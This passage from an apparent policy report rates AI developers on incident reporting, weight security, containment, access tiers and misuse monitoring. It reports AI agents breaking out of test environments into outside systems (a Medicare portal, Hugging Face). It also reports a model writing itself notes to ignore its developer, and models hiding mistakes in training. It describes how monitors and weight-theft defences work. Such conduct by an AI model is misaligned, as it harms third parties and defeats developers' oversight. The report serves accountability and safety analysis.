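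- 19 September: the Australian prime minister's office learns of the Medicare incident.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was the first to disclose it publicly. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI gave its account 41 days later. OpenAI had signed the EU Code, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is unclear whether the Code covers a test of unreleased models. Because nobody was hurt, the incident would probably have been reportable under SB 53 only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. California would publish any report only as part of an anonymised summary.

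The Australian case is the best documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events day by day from them. OpenAI found the incident while looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia at least 29 days later, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

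84 days passed between the breach and the email. For up to 55 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, and for the other 29 or more it knew but hadn't told the Australian government. The incident wouldn't have qualified for reporting under SB 53, because it hurt nobody and exposed only aggregate statistics and internal files. If it had, the law's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August.

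Assistant minister Andrew Charlton said that incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had fallen short, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites the Australian broadcaster ABC. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. Government sources nevertheless thought the company was unlikely to have broken Australian law. A taskforce is looking for gaps in the reporting rules, and ministers plan to pass a law on AI safety standards in early 2027.

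The Australian government was also slow, taking nine days after the email to brief the prime minister's office. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident the same day, after a ministerial aide asked whether anyone had told it. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement, so telling a government promptly can delay public disclosure.

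Anthropic disclosed its breaches itself, but also late. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dated the tests involved to April, more than three months before the disclosure. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reported that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had also disclosed incidents months after they happened.

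### OpenAI's disclosure rules and the California lawsuit

OpenAI already had a written procedure when these incidents happened. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, three weeks before the Medicare breach, to show how its practices fit the new laws. The framework describes a response plan for many types of incident, which OpenAI can start after an alert from automated monitoring, an employee's concern, a user's complaint or a press enquiry. It commits the company to report within "the required deadlines" if the company decides that the law requires a report. When no law applies, OpenAI would consider contacting outsiders but does not promise to do so.

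After the wiki incident, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. OpenAI published its own rules on 16 September. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, any employee can flag a suspected incident to the safety and alignment teams. If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI promises to publish it within six business days, or twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer, particularly if they involve other organisations.

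These rules cover much more than SB 53 does. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI released details of six incidents on the same day. In one, a model wrote notes telling itself to ignore its developer's messages. In another, models hid mistakes during training. Hardly any of these would qualify as critical safety incidents in California, though such reports could reveal problems before they cause harm. The disclosures were slow, however, with the oldest incident dating from October 2025, about 11 months earlier.

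The rules are weakest for incidents like the Medicare breach. Under the twelve-day rule, OpenAI would have had to publish by 28 August if it had classified the incident on the day it was recorded, but it could have taken longer because the incident involved another organisation. The deadlines are also for telling the public, so a company could meet them without contacting the organisation its agents had broken into. OpenAI said it was still working on ways to report incidents to the US government and wanted to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

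On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80. The incidents vary in seriousness, and no court has tested the claims. Bonta also complained that OpenAI had failed to give detailed information on dozens of the incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

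According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified, and that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the incidents. The reports about Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI support its claim that the problem is widespread, but they don't explain the difference between 27 and 80.

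The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and a claim of public nuisance, although SB 53 was already in force. One plausible reason is that SB 53's definition is too narrow. The number OpenAI gave investigators is now part of the case against it, which illustrates the worry raised at the 2023 workshop. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to count their incidents less carefully. A law could reduce this incentive by limiting how prosecutors use incident reports filed on time, while still penalizing companies that hide incidents.

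### Sharing between companies and with governments

Companies exchange information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum also publishes technical reports, including some on how to implement safety frameworks.

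Forum members share sensitive information privately. This is sensible because publishing an unfixed vulnerability would help attackers, but it prevents outsiders from judging how much the companies tell each other. Wang and colleagues credited 9 of the 16 companies they scored with sharing information with other companies. They credited seven with belonging to a body that shares information about risks, largely because of their Forum membership.

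Only 2 of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they shared non-public information with a government, through their testing agreements with CAISI. All 16 belonged to a consortium run by CAISI, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members shared non-public information there. Wang and colleagues also didn't count selling AI to the government, testifying to Congress or responding to an investigation as information sharing.

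The evidence for that finding ends in December 2024, and companies can't always disclose what they tell officials. Still, *MIT Technology Review* found something similar that year when it asked the seven original signatories what they had done. According to Wang and colleagues, the six that replied gave less evidence of progress on information sharing than on technical measures such as red teaming.

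### Notice before training and release

The US government briefly required something close to registration of training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report runs above 10^26 computing operations to the federal government, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model and covers developers that have only begun training one, but it doesn't require them to register the run. New York will register developers rather than their training runs.

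The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a threshold of 10^25 operations, so notice may be due before training ends. Officials therefore learn that a large model is coming, but not what the developer expects it to do. One survey respondent wanted registration to include the training data and the number of parameters, a rough measure of a model's size.

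Governments usually learn about new models before release when they test them. The US and UK institutes published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and Google has said it gave the UK institute early access to Gemini 3. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU Code have a firmer duty to give the AI Office a report on a new model by the time they release it in the EU. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold, which might happen months before release.

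No developer appears to have a policy of warning people whom a model may harm before the model is released. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, an affected party, but only after the breach. The reporting rules in the EU, California and New York concern telling officials, so under them a private organisation might not be notified if an AI agent breaks into its systems.

There is little evidence on whether labs tell each other about upcoming releases. Schuett and colleagues noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day in 2023, which they thought was unlikely to be a coincidence. Companies that did coordinate release dates would have reason to keep quiet, because competition authorities might object. Participants at the workshop named antitrust law as an obstacle to cooperation between labs.

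### Adoption levels

OpenAI scores 3 for reporting incidents because Australian government documents confirm that it reported the Medicare breach. Adoption levels don't measure promptness, and the high score is uncomfortable given that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its safety practices. Anthropic scores 2 because it disclosed its own breaches in some detail. The others score 1 on the assumption that their frameworks comply with SB 53, which requires them to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

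OpenAI and Anthropic each score 2 for sharing security information because other labs can read the same public accounts. xAI scores 0 because it promised at Seoul only to "work toward" information sharing. Advance notice between labs is marked "not observable" because the public would not see a private warning to a rival.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 grades for information sharing, which range from Anthropic's B+ to xAI's D, aren't enough to determine these scores. This is because only one of the ten indicators in that category covers incident reporting and government notification, and the evidence predates all the disclosures described above.

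| Practice | Endorsement mean | Position in 2023 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting safety incidents | 1.72 | No public statements found | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Australia confirms a report from OpenAI; Anthropic disclosed three breaches; the rest have framework duties under SB 53 |
| Sharing security information across the industry | 1.49 | Not recorded | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Two published accounts of their own incidents; Google and Meta made the 2023 promise to the White House |
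| Registering large training runs | 1.06 | Not recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | EU law requires notice of large models, but no developer commits to registering its runs |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 0.90 | Not recorded | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Government institutes published pre-release tests of two developers' models; Google reports early access; xAI has the EU Code duty |
| Notifying affected parties | 0.89 | Not recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No policy of warning people before a release |
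| Notifying other labs | 0.44 | GPT-4 and Claude came out on the same day, possibly by coincidence | not observable | not observable | not observable | not observable | not observable | Private notice between rivals would leave no public trace |

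## Security and containment of models

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model can restrict it, retrain it or switch it off only while nobody else has a copy. Eight of the 2023 survey's statements concern keeping that control. Respondents most strongly supported a response plan for security incidents such as cyberattacks (1.74) and protection against state-sponsored or industrial espionage (1.63). Compliance with security standards scored 1.48. Dual control, which requires at least two people to make each critical decision, scored 1.43, and "military-grade" security that eventually matches that of intelligence agencies scored 1.40. Background checks on directors, executives and key employees scored 1.33, as did containing dangerous models, for example by cutting them off from outside networks. Tracking every copy of a model's weights scored 1.31.

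Schuett and colleagues made five of the eight statements optional, so fewer than 40 people rated those. On the security standards statement, 13.7% of respondents answered "I don't know". The paper attributes this to the statement's examples, such as ISO/IEC 27001, which may have been too specific.

### Why theft defeats other safeguards

Most safeguards work only when the developer runs the model. Filters that block dangerous requests, misuse monitoring and account bans all depend on people sending their queries to the company. Someone who has copied the weights can run the model elsewhere without these safeguards. They can also retrain it to stop refusing, much as OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to see how dangerous it could become.

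*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, data and expertise, but a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND put the running cost below $0.005 per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), so $78,000, a thousandth of GPT-4's training cost, buys more than 15 billion tokens.

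Developers cannot undo a leak. Citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

Weights do have one property that helps defenders, which is their size. Copying a file of size S over a connection limited to a rate B takes

t = S / B

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the company caps outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice. The same connection could carry only about 250,000 tokens per second to customers, at four bytes each. That would be plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular product, and raising the cap would shorten the theft. RAND's experts were sharply divided on such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others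 thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, each meant to stop a different class of attacker. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees. They estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND generally placed each defence at the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the method that the defence blocks.

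| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, funding for rapid incident response |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that makes weights hard to copy, an insider threat programme |
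| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, protection of weights while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

The levels are cumulative, and each should block the routes that its attackers could plausibly use. SL2 does not cover insiders, and some attack methods become a concern only at SL4 or SL5. Strength against one method doesn't make up for weakness against another, so a thief can still take a forgotten copy from a less secure server even if the main network is very well protected. The most popular of the survey's eight practices, an incident response plan, belongs at SL2. Dual control fits at SL3, and military-grade security corresponds to SL4 or SL5.

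RAND offers the levels to guide security teams' decisions, and no one certifies companies against them. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed a lot about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved. A task force of engineers and security specialists has since drafted a standard for it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore starts with the work that takes longest, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip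 makers to add security features to their designs.

A company can also drop to a lower security level without changing its defences, because the levels depend on what attackers can do. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help less-resourced attackers. If a criminal group can use a model that can find unknown software flaws, as GPT-6 Astra can, defences designed to stop criminals may no longer be enough.

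### Where the developers' commitments fall

Of the five developers, Google DeepMind refers most directly to RAND's levels. The others describe attackers or controls, so placing them on the scale takes some judgement. Developers revise these documents often, so the table gives the version used for each.

| Developer and policy | Published aim | Nearest RAND level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Keep its ASL-3 measures and protect against insiders; recommend SL4 for the industry | About SL3 |
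| OpenAI, April 2025 | A list of security controls for models at its High capability level | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | SL2 for its weapons and hacking thresholds, SL3 or SL4 for its AI research thresholds, as recommendations to the industry | SL2 to SL4, conditional |
| Meta, February 2025 | Prevent hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | None |
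| xAI, August 2025 | Stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing the model | SL3 at most |

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL) set stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Deployment standards govern how people use a model, and security standards protect its weights and related systems from unauthorised access. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4 and described more than 100 security controls. These included two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing traffic, which rely on the weights being large, as in the calculation above.

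ASL-3 was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not a state that specifically targeted Anthropic. The company had narrowed it a week earlier by excluding sophisticated insiders. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it reversed that change in February 2026. Thezvi approved of the reversal and of the recommendation that the industry reach SL4. That recommendation is weaker than the commitment in the old policy, which required Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. GovAI explains that Anthropic now thinks some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, and gives a RAND security level as an example.

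Google DeepMind similarly noted that it might not adopt its levels unless other developers did the same. Both companies' conditions make sense when a rival has an equally capable model with weaker security. A foreign intelligence service can steal that model instead, so expensive protection at one company does little for the public. But this argument doesn't work for the company with the most capable model, because no rival has an equivalent to steal. Stelling and colleagues raise a related objection to frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, because the whole industry could lower its standards together.

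OpenAI's list is harder to classify because it doesn't specify an attacker. Its 2025 framework also did not define security controls for Critical models, a gap that became more pressing when Astra reached that level in cybersecurity. Meta's wording lets the company decide that a protection costs too much. That matters less for models whose weights Meta has published, since nobody needs to steal them, but it has not published the weights of Muse Spark.

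The EU Code sets a minimum standard for the other four. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must define which attackers they intend to stop, and must include non-state outsiders and insiders. That is close to SL3, so by signing, OpenAI and xAI have in effect promised more than they do in their own frameworks.

### Insiders, vetting and copies of the weights

RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk but disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that a company must cut the number drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to let researchers work with a model through software that never gives them the full weights.

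Dual control has a similar purpose, since it means a spy has to recruit two people. Anthropic's rule covers access to weights, and in 2024 OpenAI described requiring several people's approval for such access. The survey's statement was broader and included decisions such as changing the training data, which could let an insider sabotage a model without stealing anything.

These measures only work if a company knows where its weights are. RAND treats gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other controls. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes also stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become less common. A company that allowed weights on these devices would fall short of SL2.

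Background checks are the practice that private companies are least equipped to carry out. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, from basic checks to candidate interviews and verified references, along with restrictions on people after they leave. They call this the closest the private sector can come to government clearance, and ask whether it would be enough. At SL4, RAND also recommends vetting investors, whom the survey's statement did not mention.

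Besides a model's weights, a spy might want the ideas behind it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal these ideas and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Limits on outgoing network traffic do not prevent such leaks. A competitor with those ideas might be able to train a similar model, although it would still need the computing power and data.

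### Scoring what should stay partly secret

Wang and colleagues split the promise companies made to the White House to protect unreleased weights into three indicators: describing cybersecurity for weights, having an insider threat programme, and giving access only to people who need it. None of the companies the paper treats as frontier developers met all three. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored 67%, Amazon and Google each scored 33%, and Meta scored 0%.

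The paper reports two different averages, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The discrepancy comes from Palantir. Wang and colleagues gave it full marks by default because, to their knowledge, it did not develop frontier models, but the text also lists it among 11 companies at 0%. The published table has ten companies at 0%, and its scores add up to 11 points out of a possible 48:

11 / 48 = 22.9%

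The 22.9% average matches the table, but it includes three points for Palantir, which has no relevant weights to protect. Counting Palantir as 0 would give 8 / 48, or 16.7%, the figure in the abstract. Excluding Palantir would give an average of 8 / 45, or 17.8%, for the other 15 companies.

These averages reflect what companies publish more than how secure they are. Anthropic lost the point on access because its policy described access management in general without mentioning model weights, which could be a gap in the document rather than in its security. Several of the companies that scored 0% develop few models themselves. The evidence also predates ASL-3.

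Developers should keep some details secret, such as a diagram of the network, the names of people who can approve access and a list of unfixed weaknesses. But RAND published its long lists of recommended measures, which spies can read too, so a developer reveals very little by saying it uses a common type of measure.

A company could safely publish the level of attacker it plans for, as Google DeepMind did. It could also publish certificates, such as those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say they hold for ISO/IEC 27001, which requires a company to have a working system for managing security risks. Such a certificate shows that a company takes security seriously, but not that it could keep out a particular attacker. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers.

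An independent attestation would be more informative. An assessor with full access could compare a company's security with a RAND level, then publish only the level, the date, what the assessment covered and whether the company had fixed the problems found. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is already a partial model for this. In an earlier version, the company promised to release key evaluation material with sensitive information removed, and the 2026 version has sections on redactions and on outside reviewers' access to the company's Risk Reports. Extending that kind of review to security would require assessors with experience of state attackers, and few assessors have that experience.

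Companies could easily publish how many people work on security, whether qualified staff are always on call, and whether the security team can overrule a product launch. The number of people who can read the weights is more sensitive, because a spy could learn from it how many potential targets there are. A rough range would reveal little and would let readers compare companies on the question that divided RAND's experts.

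### Containment after the 2026 incidents

Security usually means protecting a model from outsiders, while containment means restricting what the model itself can access. Stelling and colleagues use "containment measures" for security controls against both theft and a model copying itself out. The two problems overlap, since a limit on outgoing traffic slows down both a hacker and a misbehaving model.

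The incidents of 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, were failures of containment. Securing the weights would not have prevented them, because the models caused the harm through the tools and connections available to them while they worked. The incidents also showed that the strength of a barrier depends on the model's hacking ability, so a sandbox (a closed environment for running software) that holds one model may fail to hold a later one that is better at finding flaws.

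OpenAI's slow discovery of the Medicare breach was at least as worrying as the breach itself, because a developer can't use its response plan in time if it can't detect a failure as it happens.

Cutting test systems off from the internet completely would prevent many such breaches, but testers would miss some abilities that show up only online. Thiergart and colleagues propose running AI-led experiments in confined environments on a network with no outside connection. They acknowledge that their draft has no measures specifically for misaligned models, although many defences against spies would also help with such models.

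Since the incidents, developers have worked on finding failures as well as on stronger safeguards like those for Astra. OpenAI has searched its old records, Anthropic monitors internal use, and METR has access at both companies. These measures are useful, and better monitoring shortens the time before someone notices a failure, but none of them would block a capable model from reaching an outside system.

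### Adoption levels

Many of the scores of 1 come from the EU Code. Its signatories agree to keep a register of every place that stores unreleased weights, to check the backgrounds of people who could access them, and to guard against models copying themselves out, for example with sandboxes. The practice in the survey also included checks on board members. OpenAI and Anthropic don't score 2 for containment because the best public evidence of their practice is a series of failures.

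Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score 2 for security standards because they announce their certificates themselves. They would score 3 if their certifiers published statements of what they had checked.

"Not observable" is a generous mark for Meta, which did not sign the Code, because the other four developers signed it without revealing anything useful to thieves. All five are marked "not observable" for military-grade security. Anthropic's "weakened" mark reflects the change from a requirement to a recommendation.

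| Practice | Endorsement mean | Position in 2023 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security incident response plan | 1.74 | Not recorded | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | OpenAI describes its plan and what triggers it; California requires the others' frameworks to cover incident response |
| Protection against espionage | 1.63 | Not recorded | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Two describe protections for weights in detail; the rest promised at Seoul to invest in insider threat safeguards |
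| Security standards | 1.48 | Not recorded | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Three announce ISO/IEC 27001 certificates; California requires frameworks to explain how they use recognised standards |
| Dual control | 1.43 | Not recorded | 2 | 2 | not observable | not observable | not observable | Two describe approval by more than one person for access to weights |
| Military-grade information security | 1.40 | Not recorded | not observable, weakened | not observable | not observable | not observable | not observable | No unconditional promise to withstand states; Anthropic now recommends SL4 to the industry |
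| Background checks | 1.33 | Not recorded | 1 | 1 | 1 | not observable | 1 | The EU Code covers people who could reach unreleased weights |
| Containment of dangerous models | 1.33 | Not recorded | 1 | 1 | 1 | not observable | 1 | The EU Code covers models copying themselves out; tests at two developers failed to contain models in 2026 |
| Tracking copies of weights | 1.31 | Not recorded | 1 | 1 | 1 | not observable | 1 | The EU Code requires a register of where weights are stored |

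## Restrictions and monitoring after release

A developer that holds the only copy of a model decides who can use it and for what. Seven of the 2023 survey's statements concern those decisions. Respondents strongly supported safety restrictions on use (1.80), such as limits on who can use a model or whether it can reach the internet. Support was almost as strong for monitoring of systems and their uses (1.75) and for state-of-the-art alignment techniques (1.75), the best available methods for making a model behave as intended.

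Support was lower for specific ways of controlling access. Know-your-customer checks, in which a company verifies who its customers are, scored 1.35. Staged deployment, which starts with a few users and widens as confidence in the model's safety grows, scored 1.33. Keeping powerful models closed, unless the developer can show that open release is safe, scored 1.25, and releasing them only through an API scored 1.19.

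Schuett and colleagues suspect that these statements were too general, because the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. Someone who wanted a staged release for a model that can hack, but not for a translation tool, could not express that on a five-point scale.

### How layered access works

It is hard to apply a single set of rules to hacking because a defender testing her own company's network asks a model for much the same help as a criminal attacking it. OpenAI therefore offers different customers different levels of access. In February 2026, it set up an access programme for security work, with an invitation-only route for teams that needed more permissive models. It later added tiers for people willing to prove that they were defenders.

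OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the current two tiers on 10 August. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, and Daybreak Red is for teams that develop attacks to test systems. To stop ordinary customers from getting dangerous help, OpenAI trains the model to refuse some requests and runs separate screening software that can block requests the model would have answered.

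OpenAI measured the effect of each tier with an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with public access and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes the screening software. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist model available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Sol's own training was almost the entire barrier to these requests, so deciding who gets Red matters far more than deciding who gets Blue. Blue is still useful for everyday work that the screening software sometimes blocks, such as investigating a break-in.

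OpenAI also applied this system to GPT-6 Astra. On 3 September, it opened Astra to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme. Paying ChatGPT users and API developers would follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* (2026) reported that the public version helps with secure code review but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw can be attacked. With its safeguards off, Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore relies on safeguards to keep ordinary customers from using these dangerous skills.

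The table gives the terms at the end of November, from a help page by OpenAI.

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can get it | Ordinary customers | Approved individuals aged 18 or over, companies and governments | Approved businesses; individuals cannot apply |
| Main uses | Secure code review, patching | Malware analysis, incident response | Authorised attacks on systems, vulnerability research |
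| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and says no purchase guarantees approval. Approved customers can't resell their access or build it into products for others, and they may test only systems they own or have permission to test. After approval, the extra permissions stay off until someone turns them on. Since 1 September, individuals have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device used to log in, which makes vetted accounts harder to steal.

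The rules became stricter with Astra's successor, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) documented on 17 November. Someone with Blue access in a Red-approved organisation can get fewer refusals from Astra but not from the newer model. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, requires separate approval even within Red.

### The cost to defenders

Layered access makes some legitimate users worse off. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that frontier models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialist model OpenAI offered before August, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test.

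Some security researchers say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the safeguards removed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays this complaint from TechCrunch. The objection is serious because these attackers never apply to a company for approval. Its weight depends on how far open models lag behind the restricted ones. If the gap is wide, a refusal denies a criminal something valuable, but if it is narrow, the refusal mostly inconveniences honest people.

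OpenAI can reply that Red exists for the researchers with the strongest need. But independent researchers can't apply for it, which seems the weakest part of the scheme because people who find software flaws often work alone.

### What monitoring can catch

Developers monitor for misuse mainly with other AI models. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, GPT-5.6 has a fast classifier that flags conversations about hacking or biology, and a slower model that then checks whether a reply breaks the rules. Other classifiers monitor GPT-5.6's internal activity while it generates a reply and can pause the reply for checking.

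The arithmetic explains why one check isn't enough. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of malicious requests but also flags 1% of innocent ones. For every 10,000 requests, the share of its flags that are correct is

0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 1%

Blocking every request that the first filter flags would shut out roughly a hundred honest users for each attacker. If a second check with the same error rates reviewed only the flagged requests, and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, about half of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes overlap, because both systems flag some of the same innocent requests, such as questions about malware.

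With Astra, OpenAI began monitoring the model's behaviour as well as the user's. It now looks for misaligned actions whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as high risk. GPT-6 Cyber contacts OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA.

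Participants at the survey's workshop asked how developers could monitor use while respecting privacy. One respondent wanted labs to save logs of interactions, but many business customers don't want theirs saved. OpenAI lets some of these customers opt out of data storage, but those who do must set up a separate safety-processing system before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

### Published misuse and removed accounts

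Three of the five developers have published accounts of misuse they caught. OpenAI lists threat intelligence reports and public reports on enforcement among its safety measures, and the Future of Life Institute names OpenAI's regular reports as one of the company's strengths. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its rules. In August 2025, Anthropic described how a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, and said it had banned the accounts. Google's threat intelligence team reported in January 2025 on how state-backed hackers were using Gemini.

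Other companies can learn from such reports what to look for, but the reports are poor evidence of how well monitoring works because each describes only the misuse a company noticed. A rise in the number of banned accounts could mean that misuse is growing or that detection has improved. A banned user can also open another account, which is one reason identity checks help monitoring.

The reports also cover only how models are used, while the statement that survey respondents endorsed included monitoring a model's impact on society as well. A fake news network is easier to detect than a slow change in how students learn or whom companies hire, and a developer sees only the part of such changes that involves its own models.

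### Staged release in practice

OpenAI's two-step launch of Astra looks like the staged deployment that survey respondents endorsed, but OpenAI planned only days between the steps. The survey describes widening access as confidence in the model's safety increases, which requires time to learn from the first users. A launch on a timetable announced in advance spreads out demand more than it tests safety. Even the short delay annoyed customers, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that Sam Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. OpenAI has been far slower to widen access to Astra's hacking abilities, which is the better example of staged deployment.

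Anthropic judged its Mythos system, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws, too dangerous for unrestricted release, and in June 2026 it released a version with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 under an export-control directive that cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic could comply because it ran the model itself, but no government can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

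### The dispute over open weights

Publishing a model's weights removes every control described so far, just as theft does, except that the developer chooses to give them up.

Supporters of open weights point to the drawbacks of closed access. Researchers can examine an open model's inner workings, while an API gives them only its answers. Hospitals and governments can run an open model on their own computers without sending private data to a company. Users also depend less on decisions made elsewhere, such as the suspension of Fable 5. Some supporters add that a handful of companies should not decide who may use a powerful technology.

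Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private, then released Muse Glimmer with open weights on 10 August 2026. At the time of the launch, which Hindustan Times reported, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged the United States to lower its barriers to open models. His argument was about national policy and did not address whether a particular model is safe to publish.

Much of the disagreement depends on what other models are available. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, publishing another adds little danger and gives defenders and researchers something useful. Releasing the first open model to reach a new level of hacking or biological skill is more dangerous, because its developer is the last party able to stop that capability from spreading. The researchers' complaint about Blue supports both sides, since it suggests that restrictions on closed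 models hurt defenders and that attackers use open models once the safeguards are gone.

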